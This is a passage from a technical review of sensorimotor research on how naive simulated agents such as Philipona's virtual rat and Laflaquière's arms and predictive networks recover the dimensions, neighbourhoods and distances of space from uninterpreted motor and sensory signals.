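In the first stage, the lights stayed still while the algorithm varied its motor signals. It used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the independent directions in a set of data and measures how much the data vary along each. Directions that matter have large values and the rest have values near zero, so the algorithm placed the boundary where the ratio between one value and the next was greatest. Here it found 14 directions. In the second stage it held its motor signals fixed while the lights moved, and found 27, which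 is three for each of the nine lights. It then put the two sets side by side. Of these 14 + 27 = 41 directions, only 35 were independent, and so the overlap was

14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

This matches Poincaré's figure for the displacements of three-dimensional space: three translations and three rotations.

The algorithm also produced the motor commands that correspond to the six dimensions. Random commands moved the rat's head, gaze and eyelids without coordination, but each of the six commands moved the head as a rigid block. The algorithm found these combinations of 300 signals without any description of a head.

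The experimenters chose linear mixing for convenience, and they point out that any continuous function would have worked. Even with linear mixing, the sensory signals depended on the motor signals in a highly nonlinear way, because the eyes, ears and whiskers don't respond in proportion to the position of the head.

### What happens to the pupils and eyelids

The simulated rat's head had 16 settings, but the algorithm found only 14. In the simulation, the only effect of closing the pupil or lowering the eyelids is to reduce the light entering the eye. The two can't be distinguished from the sensory signals, so the algorithm counts them as one setting in each eye.

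The amount of light entering each eye is still among the 14, but it isn't among the six. The nine lights in the rat's world have a fixed brightness, and they can't move in a way that dims one eye's view while leaving the images, the sounds and the other eye's view unchanged, so this change is not in the overlap. Turning one eye in its socket is excluded for the same reason. The lights could move to shift the image in that eye, but the other eye's view would change as well.

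The result would be different if the lights could vary in brightness. An agent that controls its pupils could then cancel a brightening by narrowing them, just as it cancels a displacement by moving. The Neurorobotics Project describes a simulated organism of this kind and says it should have one more dimension of compensable change. To see why, suppose the sliding eye has a pupil that multiplies all the readings by *a*, and the lamp's brightness multiplies them by *b*, so that **s** = *ab* · *g*(*e* − *m*).

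| Eye on a line with one lamp | Body | World | Both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil, fixed brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pupil, fixed brightness | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No pupil, variable brightness | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pupil and variable brightness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, the agent counts two dimensions in a world with one spatial dimension. If all the lights around the virtual rat could brighten together, its count should rise to seven. The algorithm counts all compensable changes. In the rat's simulation, these are all spatial because the designers kept the brightness of the lights constant.

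The designers also chose how many lights there were. The overlap can't have more dimensions than either of the sets that form it, and a single light of fixed brightness can move in only three independent ways. The same rat would therefore have counted at most three dimensions if there had been only one light.

### Six dimensions of movement and three of space

The count of six doesn't by itself show that space has three dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions allows *n* independent translations and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 independent rotations, so a three-dimensional space gives 3 + 3 = 6. But a six-dimensional space in which objects could translate but not rotate would also give six. To distinguish these cases, an agent needs to know how its displacements combine.

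The second half of the theory addresses this by having the agent issue the same small motor command in many different states of the surroundings and record how its sensations begin to change in each. Together, these records describe how the displacement affects any sensory state the surroundings can produce. From the records for two displacements, the agent can calculate whether their order matters, as it does for a step and a turn but not for two steps. An operation called the Lie bracket measures how much the order matters, and Philipona and colleagues prove that the brackets an agent computes from its sensations match those of the displacements themselves.

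Philipona and colleagues did not implement this half in the simulation, so the six commands the algorithm found were arbitrary mixtures of translation and rotation, which it could not separate. They wrote that they were conducting their first successful experiments on estimating the bracket, which would allow an algorithm to tell translations from rotations, and rotations about one centre from rotations about another.

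The bracket would also solve the problem of the pupils. Dimming the view and then taking a step has the same result as taking the step first, and the order doesn't matter for turns either. No rigid displacement in three dimensions commutes with all the others in this way, because every translation fails to commute with some rotation, and every rotation with some translation. An agent that found seven dimensions could therefore identify the one that commutes with all the rest and exclude it. This wouldn't work in the one-dimensional world of the table, because sliding along a line commutes with dimming, so the bracket can't distinguish the two.

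### Keeping the agent and the world still in turn

The count also depends on periods in which only the agent changes and periods in which only the world does. The experimenters arranged both in the simulation. An animal can hold roughly still while the world changes, but it can't keep the world still while it moves.

Lapses tend to make the count too high. If one light drifts while only the rat should be moving, the algorithm attributes the resulting sensory changes to the rat, whose body then seems to have 15 dimensions instead of 14. The joint count already includes everything the lights can do, so it stays at 35 and the overlap becomes 15 + 27 − 35 = 7. An eye that turns while the agent should be still has the same effect, because the algorithm attributes its movement to the world.

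A naive agent could partly check for this by returning to an earlier motor state and seeing whether the earlier sensory state also returns. If it doesn't, something outside has changed. But the agent has to measure both tangent spaces from the same reference state, so it might rarely be able to do so in a world that keeps changing.

### From a millionth of a degree to a tenth

Tangent spaces are exact only for infinitely small movements. With larger movements, the sensory states lie on a curved surface, and a method that looks for flat directions miscounts the dimensions, just as it would count three for a curved sheet of paper. Philipona and colleagues say that the method in their first paper for estimating the body's tangent space needed "an unrealistic level of accuracy". For the rat, they used the rates at which signals changed and repeatedly refined the exploratory movements until each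 had a clear effect of its own.

The independent reimplementation shows that the count can be fragile. Its first organism has two eyes, each with three coordinates of position and three of orientation, and faces three lights of fixed brightness. The count should therefore be 12 + 9 − 15 = 6. In the example run printed in the Neurorobotics Project's source code, the estimates are instead 10, 5 and 11, which gives 4. Some directions probably affected the sensors too weakly for the program to detect.

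Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2012), in *A non-linear approach to space dimension perception by a naive agent*, measured how large the movements could get before the count failed. Their agent was a head with two eyes, each with 20 light-sensitive cells, at the centre of a sphere with a radius of one metre. Three lights moved over the surface of the sphere. The head and each eye could rotate about three axes but not change position, so the body had nine dimensions of movement and the lights had six. Together they had 12, so the overlap was 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. The space was also three-dimensional, but the count of three came from rotations, the only movements the lights and the head had in common. An agent that slides and turns on a flat table would also count three, from two translations and one rotation.

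For each size of movement, from 10⁻⁶ to 10 degrees, Laflaquière and colleagues ran 100 trials with 1,000 movements in each condition. The linear method did well at 10⁻⁶ degrees but got steadily worse as the movements grew. They replaced it with curvilinear component analysis, which flattens a curved set of data into one dimension, then two, then more, while preserving the distances between neighbouring points as closely as possible. The error in those distances drops sharply once there are enough dimensions.

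At first this made things worse. The new method never estimated the body's dimensions or the joint dimensions correctly, and it got the lights' dimensions right in only about 40% of trials. Curvature couldn't be the cause, since the size of the movements made no difference. Laflaquière and colleagues found that the method failed because some movements changed the sensations far more than others. The data therefore formed something like a long, thin ribbon, and a method that tolerates small deviations misses the ribbon's width and counts one dimension instead of two.

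They dealt with this by having the agent enlarge its movements, after each round of exploration, in the directions that had the weakest effects. If σ₁ is the strongest effect and σⱼ the effect in direction *j*, the agent multiplies its movements in direction *j* by ln(σ₁/σⱼ) + 1, up to a limit of 10. For example, movements in a direction with a hundredth of the strongest effect become about 5.6 times as large. After ten rounds, the non-linear method gave satisfactory estimates for movements of up to about 0.1 degrees, and up to 1 degree for the lights alone.

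This is an improvement by a factor of 100,000, and Laflaquière and colleagues consider 0.1 degrees a reasonable amplitude for a robot, though an ordinary human glance covers several degrees. Their best results also came from a version that first adjusts the exploration with movements of 10⁻⁶ degrees and then enlarges them, so it still relies on the tiny movements they were trying to avoid. The version that uses full-sized movements throughout works up to about 0.1 degrees, but its results worsen faster beyond that.

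### Starting from similar sensors

An older approach to unknown sensors and motors yields much more than the number of dimensions. In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) simulated a robot in a room of 6 by 4 metres and gave a learning program its 29 sensor readings and two motor signals without saying what they meant. Twenty-four of the sensors, including a broken one, were for measuring the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions. Another measured the battery's voltage, and the other four made up a compass. The motor signals set the speeds of two treads, like those of a tank.

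The program relied on the fact that neighbouring sensors of the same kind usually have similar readings. It moved the robot at random for five simulated minutes and compared every pair of sensors by their readings at each moment and by how often each value occurred. These comparisons put the 23 working distance sensors into one group and left each of the others by itself. The program then looked for an arrangement of points in which sensors with similar readings lay close together. Two dimensions were enough, and the points formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor was.

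With this layout, the program could detect patterns of motion sweeping round the ring. It tried 32 motor commands over 20 minutes and averaged the pattern that each produced. The two main components of these patterns corresponded to turning on the spot and driving forwards, and the program found the commands that produced each movement. It then learned behaviours for following walls and travelling between recognisable places.

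The ring's two dimensions come from how the sensors are arranged on the robot, not from the room. The number of basic movements also doesn't match the number of independent displacements. The robot has two basic movements, turning and driving, but it takes three numbers to describe where it is and which way it faces. It can't move sideways directly, but it can reach a place beside it by turning, driving and turning back.

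Pierce and Kuipers assume that nothing in the world changes unless the robot moves. Their program therefore never compares the robot's movements with those of objects, and it can't use compensation to separate spatial changes from others. It relies instead on similarity between sensors, which depends on how they encode their signals. If a random matrix had blended the 29 readings, as it blended the rat's, the program would no longer have had separate signals from neighbouring sensors to compare. The overlap method would still work if the blending lost no information.

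However, the overlap method can't handle the tank-like robot without modification, for the same reason that Terekhov and O'Regan's method fails for an agent that walks. The robot's motor signals are speeds, which don't determine its position in the room. Pierce and Kuipers avoid this problem by looking at how a motor command changes the sensor readings rather than which readings go with it.

Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, describe the 1997 result as the solution to "a very restricted version of this problem", which they were trying to extend to physical robots. The 1997 simulation had no sensor noise or inertia, and its designers had chosen the operations the program used to build its useful quantities, such as finding the nearest point in the ring of distances. They acknowledged that a robot with a camera would need other operations.

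## How can positions and distances be recovered from motor states?

The virtual rat's algorithm determined that the head could move in six independent ways, but not where the head was. To locate its sensor, an agent has to recognise when two postures put the sensor in the same place, then work out which places are neighbours and how far apart they are. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2015) argue in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* that the agent should look for this information in its motor states, because its sensations depend too much on its surroundings.

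In one example, an agent slides two light sensors along a line among five lamps. As the sensors move, their two readings trace a curve. If the lamps are rearranged, the same movement traces a completely different curve. A map based on the readings alone would therefore change with the lamps, even though the line stays the same.

### Postures that always give the same sensation

Suppose the agent has a second motor, so that one slider carries another and the sensors sit at *x* = *m*₁ + *m*₂. The settings (1, 4), (2, 3) and (3, 2) all put the sensors at 5, so they give the same readings. When the lamps move, the readings change, but they are still the same for all three settings. The agent can therefore group its motor states by noticing which ones always produce the same sensation. Each group forms a slanting line in the plane of motor settings and corresponds to one position of the sensors.

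In general, the group of a motor state **m** contains every motor state **m**′ for which

φ(**m**′, **e**) = φ(**m**, **e**) for every state **e** of the environment.

Laflaquière and colleagues call such a group a "point of view". To see why it corresponds to a position, write **p** = *f*(**m**) for the position of the sensor in the motor state **m**, and *g*(**p**, **e**) for the sensation at that position. The sensorimotor law is then φ(**m**, **e**) = *g*(*f*(**m**), **e**), and the agent knows neither *f* nor *g*. If two motor states put the sensor in the same position, their sensations agree in every scene. Conversely, if no two positions in a scene give the same sensation, then equal sensations imply equal positions. Therefore

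φ(**m**, **e**) = φ(**m**′, **e**) exactly when *f*(**m**) = *f*(**m**′).

If *f* and *g* are continuous, nearby positions also produce similar sensations. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz call this relation the topological invariant because it holds whatever the scene contains. The agent can use it to tell which positions are neighbours and how many dimensions they span.

### An arm with a motor to spare

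The 2015 simulation used a flat robot arm with three segments, each one unit long, and a simple retina at its tip. Three numbers describe the retina's position and orientation, but the arm had four motors, so it could pass through a continuous cycle of postures without moving the retina, much as a person can raise and lower an elbow while a fingertip rests on a table. Each set of postures that gave the retina the same position and orientation formed a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of motor states.

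Laflaquière and colleagues took 2,500 postures that put the retina within an area of 2 by 1.5 units, and approximated the loop through each posture by 100 points. They measured the distance between two loops by finding, for each posture in either loop, the nearest posture in the other, and taking the largest of these gaps (the Hausdorff distance). They then used curvilinear component analysis, the flattening technique from the 2012 work on counting dimensions, to arrange the loops so that neighbouring ones stayed together.

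Two dimensions of the resulting structure corresponded to the retina's position, and the third, which looped back on itself, corresponded to its orientation. The structure is a plane combined with a circle. The possible placements of an arrow on a tabletop have the same structure, because the arrow can lie anywhere and point in any direction.

To save computing time, the program traced the loops with the arm's Jacobian, a table of how fast the retina moves when each joint turns, instead of having the agent find them from its sensations. A naive agent would not have this table, so the simulation shows what structure the groups have, but not that an agent can find those groups.

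Two other studies come closer to showing that. In *Learning an internal representation of the end-effector configuration space*, Laflaquière, Terekhov and colleagues (2013) trained a small neural network on an arm with three joints and a retina that kept a fixed orientation. The network turned each of 1,000 random postures into two numbers, and training adjusted it until postures with similar sensations received similar numbers. At any posture, there is one direction in which the joints can turn without moving the retina. The network's estimate of this direction was off by 4.8 degrees on average when the retina had six light receptors, and by 1.5 degrees when a sensor reported its position directly. However, the researchers chose in advance how many numbers the network would use, and its map was uneven because the distances on it came from the receptors.

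In *Where do I move my sensors?*, Marcel, Argentieri and Gas assume only that the agent can tell whether two sensations are the same. Their arm has two joints and carries a camera with a single black-or-white pixel. In front of a half-black, half-white background, the agent can sort its postures into just two groups, and most of the matches within them are accidental. Each new background separates some of these false matches. The arm repeated the same 400 postures in front of 1,000 backgrounds, and the distance between two postures was defined as the share of backgrounds in which they gave different sensations.

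When a random straight line divided each background, this measure grew in proportion to the true distance, because a line is more likely to pass between two points that are further apart. With a blotchy random pattern, it levelled off at large distances, because points much further apart than the size of a blotch are all equally unrelated. Both kinds of background gave the correct neighbourhoods.

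### Separating position from everything else the agent controls

If the arm had a motor for a pupil, each pupil size would give its own groups of postures, and the recovered structure would gain a dimension that has nothing to do with space. Laflaquière and colleagues acknowledged this in 2015. Three years later, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, removed such dimensions with a version of Poincaré's test. Starting from one group of postures, M₀, the agent keeps another group M only if, for every state **e** of the environment, there is a state **e**′ such that

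φ(M, **e**) = φ(M₀, **e**′).

In words, the environment must be able to produce the same sensory change as the agent's movement. Laflaquière and colleagues call these changes "redundant". Moving the retina to the left meets this condition, because the lights could have moved to the right. Narrowing the pupil does not meet it if the lights can't dim. The condition has to hold for every **e**, which rules out coincidences in a single scene.

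The agent can't put the environment into the state **e**′, but it can wait for the environment to change and then try to regain its earlier sensation by moving. If a movement cancels the change, that movement has the same sensory effect as the opposite change in the environment, so it passes the test.

As with the overlap method, if all the lights could dim together, this would add a dimension to the representation. Laflaquière and colleagues accept this, but reply that it would still be useful to an agent that can compensate for such changes.

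Their first simulation used the same kind of arm and ten lights that moved as one rigid object without rotating. The arm began in a random posture. The lights visited roughly 4,000 positions on a square grid 12 units wide, and after each move the agent looked for a posture that would restore its previous sensation. Between moves, there was a 10% chance that the arrangement of the lights would change, which no posture could compensate for.

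The agent found 648 compensating postures. Most of the other displacements would have taken the retina beyond the arm's three-unit reach or too close to the arm's base, and the search missed one possible displacement. The retina faced the same way in all 648 postures. Since the lights never turned, the agent treated turning its retina as a change of state, like narrowing a pupil.

When Laflaquière and colleagues mapped the groups of postures, they got a two-dimensional surface on which neighbouring positions were still neighbours. But the surface curled up into a tube, and the program had to cut it to lay it flat. Equal steps in the room had very different lengths on this surface, because its distances came from joint angles.

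The program again used a shortcut, calculating each compensating posture from the arm's geometry and the true displacement of the lights rather than from the readings of the six light receptors. Laflaquière and colleagues call the method illustrative and unrealistic as an account of development.

### Why a still scene leaves distances open

The light sensor in Terekhov and O'Regan's tray shows why distances are harder to recover. Its motor readings 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the positions 0, 1, 3 and 4, and in scene A it records the brightnesses 7, 2, 5 and 8. It would record the same values if it stopped at the evenly spaced positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in a scene that had these brightnesses there. More generally, if space were stretched unevenly, and the sensor's positions and the scene were stretched with it, the agent's data would stay the same. Visiting other still scenes doesn't help, because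 the same stretching would leave the data from those scenes unchanged too.

A scene that moves rigidly rules out this stretching. When scene A shifts by 3, the brightnesses 7 and 2 move from readings 0 and 1 to readings 2 and 3. The motor step from 2 to 3 now produces the same sensations as the step from 0 to 1 did before, so the two steps cover equal distances.

The step from 1 to 2 covers twice as much, but the agent can't learn this from these four readings, because no other step has the same length and the sensor never stops halfway. It needs one more reading, at position 2, which we can call 1.5. It can then follow the same pair of brightnesses through a series of shifts:

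| Shift of scene A | Motor readings that give 7 and 2 | True positions (unknown to the agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |

All four steps are equal, and the step from 1 to 2 consists of two of them.

### The parallelogram

The general derivation uses one more property of space: moving the scene has the same effect on the sensor as moving the sensor the opposite way. If **e** + δ is the scene **e** after a rigid shift by δ, then

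*g*(**p**, **e** + δ) = *g*(**p** − δ, **e**).

Suppose that the motor states **m**₁ and **m**₂ give two sensations before the shift, and that **m**₁′ and **m**₂′ give the same two sensations after it. For the first pair,

*g*(**p**₁, **e**) = *g*(**p**₁′, **e** + δ) = *g*(**p**₁′ − δ, **e**).

Since no two positions in a scene give the same sensation, **p**₁ = **p**₁′ − δ. The same reasoning gives **p**₂ = **p**₂′ − δ. Subtracting one equation from the other removes δ:

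**p**₂′ − **p**₁′ = **p**₂ − **p**₁.

The two motor steps therefore move the sensor by the same distance in the same direction, and the four positions form a parallelogram. The agent doesn't need to know how far the scene moved. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz call this relationship between motor steps the metric invariant. Terekhov and O'Regan's φ functions express the same relationship for a whole range of motor readings at once.

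Laflaquière (2020) proves the converse in *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration*. Suppose two motor steps move the sensor by the same displacement, and **m**₁′ in the shifted scene gives the sensation that **m**₁ gave in the original one. Then **p**₁′ = **p**₁ + δ. Adding the common displacement to both sides gives **p**₂′ = **p**₂ + δ, so **m**₂′ must give the sensation that **m**₂ gave. An agent that knows the two steps are equivalent can therefore predict the result of one from its experience of the other, which gives a predictive agent a reason to learn about distance.

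### Making equal steps equal

In the first simulation from *Discovering space*, the lights moved, but the agent compensated for each displacement from only one starting posture, so it never found two different motor steps that compensated for the same displacement. In the second simulation, Laflaquière and colleagues had the agent compensate for each displacement from many starting postures. All the steps that compensate for one displacement should have the same length, so the program replaced each step's length with the average of their lengths.

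This doesn't make the lengths consistent with one another. If the lights move by one unit and later by two, the program averages the two sets of steps separately, so the second average may not be twice the first. Laflaquière and colleagues therefore fitted all the points into a space of two or three dimensions, which forces the lengths to be consistent, and measured the distances again. They repeated the averaging and fitting ten times.

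The two-dimensional version no longer needed a cut, and it matched the true grid of positions up to an affine transformation, which stretches and slants the whole grid evenly. In three dimensions the grid came out slightly bent, because the program required opposite sides of each small square to have equal lengths but placed no such requirement on the diagonals. A sheet of paper can bend in the same way without any of its small squares changing size. The parallelogram equation would rule out this bending because it requires equal steps to have the same direction as well as the same length, but the simulation used only the lengths. The flat map therefore depends partly on the designers' choice of two dimensions, although an agent could in principle estimate the number of dimensions from its data.

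As a test, Laflaquière and colleagues had the program find the shortest route between two points by way of nearby ones. The retina followed curved paths through the room before the correction and straight ones afterwards. The program needed only the distances to do this, and the researchers don't claim that an agent must build a map. They think that spatial knowledge consists in being able to make predictions, for example that a certain set of motor commands would all lead to the present sensation. In this simulation, too, the program calculated the compensating steps from the true displacements, whereas the network that Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz trained in 2019 had to find the equivalences from sensations.

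### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose the agent represents each position **p** by **h** = A**p** + **b**, where A is a matrix that loses no information and **b** is a fixed shift. This is an affine transformation. The **b** cancels when we subtract one position from another, so

**h**₂′ − **h**₁′ = A(**p**₂′ − **p**₁′) = A(**p**₂ − **p**₁) = **h**₂ − **h**₁.

Every affine copy of the true positions therefore satisfies all the equalities the agent can discover by shifting scenes. Such a copy may be enlarged, shrunk, rotated, stretched in only one direction, or slanted like italic type.

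An affine transformation preserves ratios of distances only for steps along the same line or parallel lines, a restriction that Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz leave out. The agent can tell that one step forward is twice as long as another, but not whether a step forward is as long as a step to the side. It also can't recognise a right angle or a circle. It therefore recovers less than the full metric structure of Euclidean space.

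*Discovering space* argues that an agent does not need the true unit of length or the orientation of an observer's axes. That is reasonable for a rotation or an overall change of size, but an agent with unequally stretched axes could misjudge which of two objects is nearer if they lay in different directions. In the second simulation, the relative scale of different directions came from the average distances between joint angles, so it depended on the arm.

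Laflaquière and colleagues suggest that observing rotations might supply the missing comparison. If a stick that points away from the agent makes a quarter turn, it lies sideways, and an agent that can compensate for the turn could learn that the stick's lengths in the two directions are equal. But their averaging procedure can't handle rotations, because the distance the sensor must travel to compensate depends on the sensor's distance from the centre of rotation, so the compensating steps aren't equal. They propose that the agent first separate rotations from translations. To do this, it could check whether the order of movements matters. It could also use the fact that a rotation eventually returns to its starting point and leaves its centre where it was.

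### The assumptions and the replies to them

Both derivations require each motor state to fix one position of the sensor, which a commanded speed or force doesn't do. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz reply that **m** can then be a reading of the posture the body has reached. *Discovering space* also assumes that the arm arrives at its posture instantly and that the sensors respond without delay. Laflaquière and colleagues call this a first approximation and keep it in all their simulations.

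Real scenes may contain two places that look alike, such as identical corners of a room. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz answer that two positions need to produce different sensations in only some scenes, because the agent learns from many scenes. If the same symmetry recurred in every scene, the agent would permanently treat the two positions as one. According to the 2015 paper, this altered notion of space would still suit the agent because it would work in every environment the agent encountered.

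The assumption that whole scenes move rigidly is harder to defend, because usually only some of the objects in view move. *Discovering space* offers two remedies. The agent could compare only part of its sensory input, such as a patch of the retina that contains the moving object, or it could move its base, which changes its sensations just as an opposite movement of the whole scene would. Laflaquière and colleagues prefer combining the two, because relying on the second would imply that only agents able to travel can develop a notion of space.

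Laflaquière's 2020 paper uses the second remedy. A person can walk across a room and take up the same posture on the other side, and each walk counts as a shift of the scene. Walking makes Terekhov and O'Regan's algorithm fail, but here it provides the displacements the agent needs, as long as the agent stands still while it compares postures. However, the recovered positions are egocentric, which means they locate the camera relative to the body but don't locate the body in the room.

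The agent must also move more often than its surroundings change, or it can't separate the effects of its own movements from the effects of those changes. Finding a compensating posture gets harder as the body gets more complex. An agent with two arms compensates for the movement of an object only if both hands move as a rigid block, which rarely happens by chance. Laflaquière and colleagues suggest that such an agent might first learn a separate space for each arm and join them later.

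## Does learning to predict sensation produce spatial structure on its own?

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz showed in 2019 that a network trained only to predict sensations can come to encode its motor states as positions in space, preserving their relative distances, but only if its surroundings move at the right moments. Nobody instructed the network to compare steps, merge postures or build a map. In the earlier simulations of *Discovering space*, the designers wrote the program to average the lengths of equivalent steps and fit them into a plane.

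### Why prediction might call for positions

Suppose two postures have produced the same sensation in every scene so far. A network that encodes both in the same way only has to learn what sensation one produces in a new scene to predict what the other will produce. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz expected equal steps to reduce what the network had to learn in the same way, so they hypothesised that training it to predict would make it capture both regularities.

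Their network has an encoder that turns the current motor state **m**ₜ into a latent representation **h**ₜ, which usually consists of three numbers. A second copy of the encoder, with the same weights, turns the next motor state into **h**ₜ₊₁. A predictor then receives **h**ₜ, **h**ₜ₊₁ and the current sensory state **s**ₜ, and outputs a guess **ŝ**ₜ₊₁ for the next sensory state. It needs the current sensory state because the agent has no other clue to where its surroundings are. Training minimises the average squared error over *K* transitions:

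Loss = (1/*K*) Σ |**ŝ**ₜ₊₁ − **s**ₜ₊₁|².

This formula contains only sensory error. The encoder changes during training only because some changes to it improve the predictions.

### Three ways to explore

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz trained the network on three kinds of experience. In each, the agent jumps from one random motor state to another and records its sensations before and after. The scene moves during the jump in the first kind, never moves in the second, and moves only between jumps in the third.

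The mathematics of the previous section shows what the network could learn from each. Let **p**ₜ and **p**ₜ₊₁ be the positions of the sensor before and after the jump, and let δ be the shift of the scene **e** from its starting place. Shifting the scene has the same effect as shifting the sensor the other way, so

**s**ₜ = *g*(**p**ₜ − δ, **e**) and **s**ₜ₊₁ = *g*(**p**ₜ₊₁ − δ, **e**).

If the scene never moves, δ is zero and the next sensation depends only on **p**ₜ₊₁. The network can learn which sensation goes with each position without using the sensor's previous position. Training therefore pushes the network to give the same code to postures that put the sensor in the same place, but not to space its codes evenly.

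If the scene moves between jumps, the network can't predict the next sensation from **p**ₜ₊₁ alone, because the scene's offset δ keeps changing. But if no two places in the scene look alike, **s**ₜ determines **p**ₜ − δ, the sensor's place within the scene. Adding the displacement **p**ₜ₊₁ − **p**ₜ gives its next place. The network therefore needs both the current sensation and the displacement, which makes distances useful for prediction.

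If the scene moves during the jump, the current sensation gives no information about where the scene will be afterwards, so the network can do no better than predict an average sensation. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz expected no spatial structure to emerge in this case. They expected only topology when the scene stayed still, and topology with regular distances when it moved between jumps.

### A grid and a room

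One of their two worlds is a grid of 10 by 10 squares that wraps round, so that a sensor leaving on the right comes back on the left. The sensor can reach 5 by 5 squares around the agent's base, and in each square it receives four values. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz built these values from random cosine waves so that they would vary smoothly from square to square. The agent has three motor settings between 0 and 1, and its sensor's position is

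**p** = 4(∛*m*₁, ∛*m*₂) − 2.

The network had to learn that the motor setting *m*₃ has no effect and that equal changes in the other two settings do not move the sensor by equal distances.

In the other world, an arm with three segments, each half a unit long, moves a camera horizontally through a room of 7 by 7 units, which contains 16 objects of random shapes and colours. The camera is tilted downwards and always faces the same way. Its images are 16 by 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and the network receives each image as a list of 768 numbers, with no indication of which pixels are neighbours. The whole room can slide by up to 1.75 units in each direction.

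Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz ran each kind of exploration 50 times in each world, with new random settings every time. Each run used 150,000 transitions.

### Two measures of a map

To compare the network's codes with the true positions, they took *N* motor states at regular intervals and computed two scores. The topological score is

*D*_topo = (1/*N*²) Σᵢⱼ (|**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ| / *H*) · exp(−50 |**p**ᵢ − **p**ⱼ| / *P*),

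where *H* and *P* are the largest distances among the codes and among the positions. The exponential is 1 for two motor states that put the sensor in the same place, and shrinks quickly as the places get further apart. A high score means that the network gives distant codes to nearby positions.

In the grid, this score depends almost entirely on whether the five sampled motor states for each square share a code. Whether adjacent squares have neighbouring codes hardly affects it, because adjacent squares are about 0.18 of the largest distance apart, which gives them a weight of exp(−8.8), or about 0.00014.

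For the metric score, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz first fitted a linear formula **q** = A**h** + **b** that came as close as possible to the true positions. This removes any overall stretching or slanting, which the agent could not have detected. They then compared distances:

*D*_metric = (1/*N*²) Σᵢⱼ ||**q**ᵢ − **q**ⱼ| − |**p**ᵢ − **p**ⱼ|| / *P*.

The score is zero if the linear formula gives exactly the right distances between all the positions.

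### What the networks learned

The results in the grid matched the predictions. When the scene moved during jumps, the network predicted average sensations and its codes had no spatial order. When the scene stayed still, the network gave the same code to all motor states that led to the same square. These codes formed a two-dimensional surface that kept neighbouring squares next to each other but spaced them unevenly. When the scene moved between jumps, the codes lined up with the true grid after the linear fit.

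The 2019 paper plots these scores as curves. *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2018), a preprint of the same work, gives approximate values for an earlier version of the experiment with ten runs per condition. In that version, the position in the grid was the square root of the motor setting, and the arm carried ten distance sensors instead of a camera and moved through a flat room. The metric score has the same formula.

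| When the scene moves | Grid: prediction error | Grid: metric score | Arm: prediction error | Arm: metric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During each jump | 0.7 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Never | 0.00000001 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Between jumps | 0.000003 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

A metric score of 0.002 in the grid means the distances were wrong by about a hundredth of a square on average, while a score of 0.13 means they were wrong by about three-quarters of a square.

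A score of 0.13 still reflects considerable information about position, since a code with none would score 0.45 on a 5 by 5 grid. If the positions run from 0 to 4, the raw motor settings would score about 0.09 without any training, because two of them increase steadily with position. Even an arbitrary encoder preserves much of the settings' order, because it is a smooth function of them. By this measure, the networks trained in a still scene did little better than the raw settings, although they learned to ignore the superfluous motor. The score improved greatly only when the scene moved between jumps.

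The geometry a network learned depended more on what it had to predict than on how accurately it predicted. In both worlds, the networks predicted most accurately in a still scene, where the task was easiest, but they captured distances less well than networks whose scene moved between jumps. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz also mention unreported experiments in which very ambiguous sensations made the predictions poor, but the network still captured both topology and distances.

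### Walls and look-alike views

The arm produced two anomalies in the 2019 experiment. In one, the codes partly followed the true positions even when the room moved during each jump, which should have removed all spatial information.

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz attribute this to the walls. The arm's base is always within 1.75 units of the centre of the room, so a camera stretched 1.5 units to the right of the base can be anywhere from 0.25 units left of the centre to 3.25 units right. A camera stretched to the left covers the opposite range, and the two ranges barely overlap. Each posture therefore has its own average view, and nearby postures have similar averages. By learning these averages, the network reduces its error a little and acquires a rough map. This can't happen in the wrapped grid, where any motor state can put the sensor in any square.

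The walls, which real rooms also have, complicate the experiment as a test of the theory. With walls, an agent can learn roughly which positions are neighbours without ever seeing what its own movements change, because each posture tends to go with certain views. The grid is therefore cleaner evidence that distances come from consistent jumps in a shifting scene.

The other anomaly appeared in still rooms, where *D*_topo was higher than in the grid. Some rooms looked nearly the same from places far apart, and the network could give such places similar codes without making worse predictions, which twisted the surface of codes. When the room moved between jumps, this ambiguity had little effect, because two places that look alike with the room in one position usually look different with it in another.

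### Larger codes and other bodies

The code's three numbers are close to the two that a flat space needs, so its small size might have forced the network to encode information compactly. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz repeated all the experiments with 25 numbers and got similar results.

However, with 25 numbers it is easier to find a linear formula that gives the right positions, even if the codes form a crumpled surface. Some surfaces bent into an extra dimension even with three numbers. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz explain that the predictor's next layer takes weighted sums of the code, so it can ignore that dimension just as the linear fit does. The 2018 preprint partly addresses the concern about crumpled surfaces with a second score, which fits the true positions to the codes instead and so penalises any bending. When the scene moved between jumps, this score was also low, at about 0.003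 in the grid and 0.014 for the arm. The arm's score was the same in a run with a one-dimensional colour camera and a code of 25 numbers.

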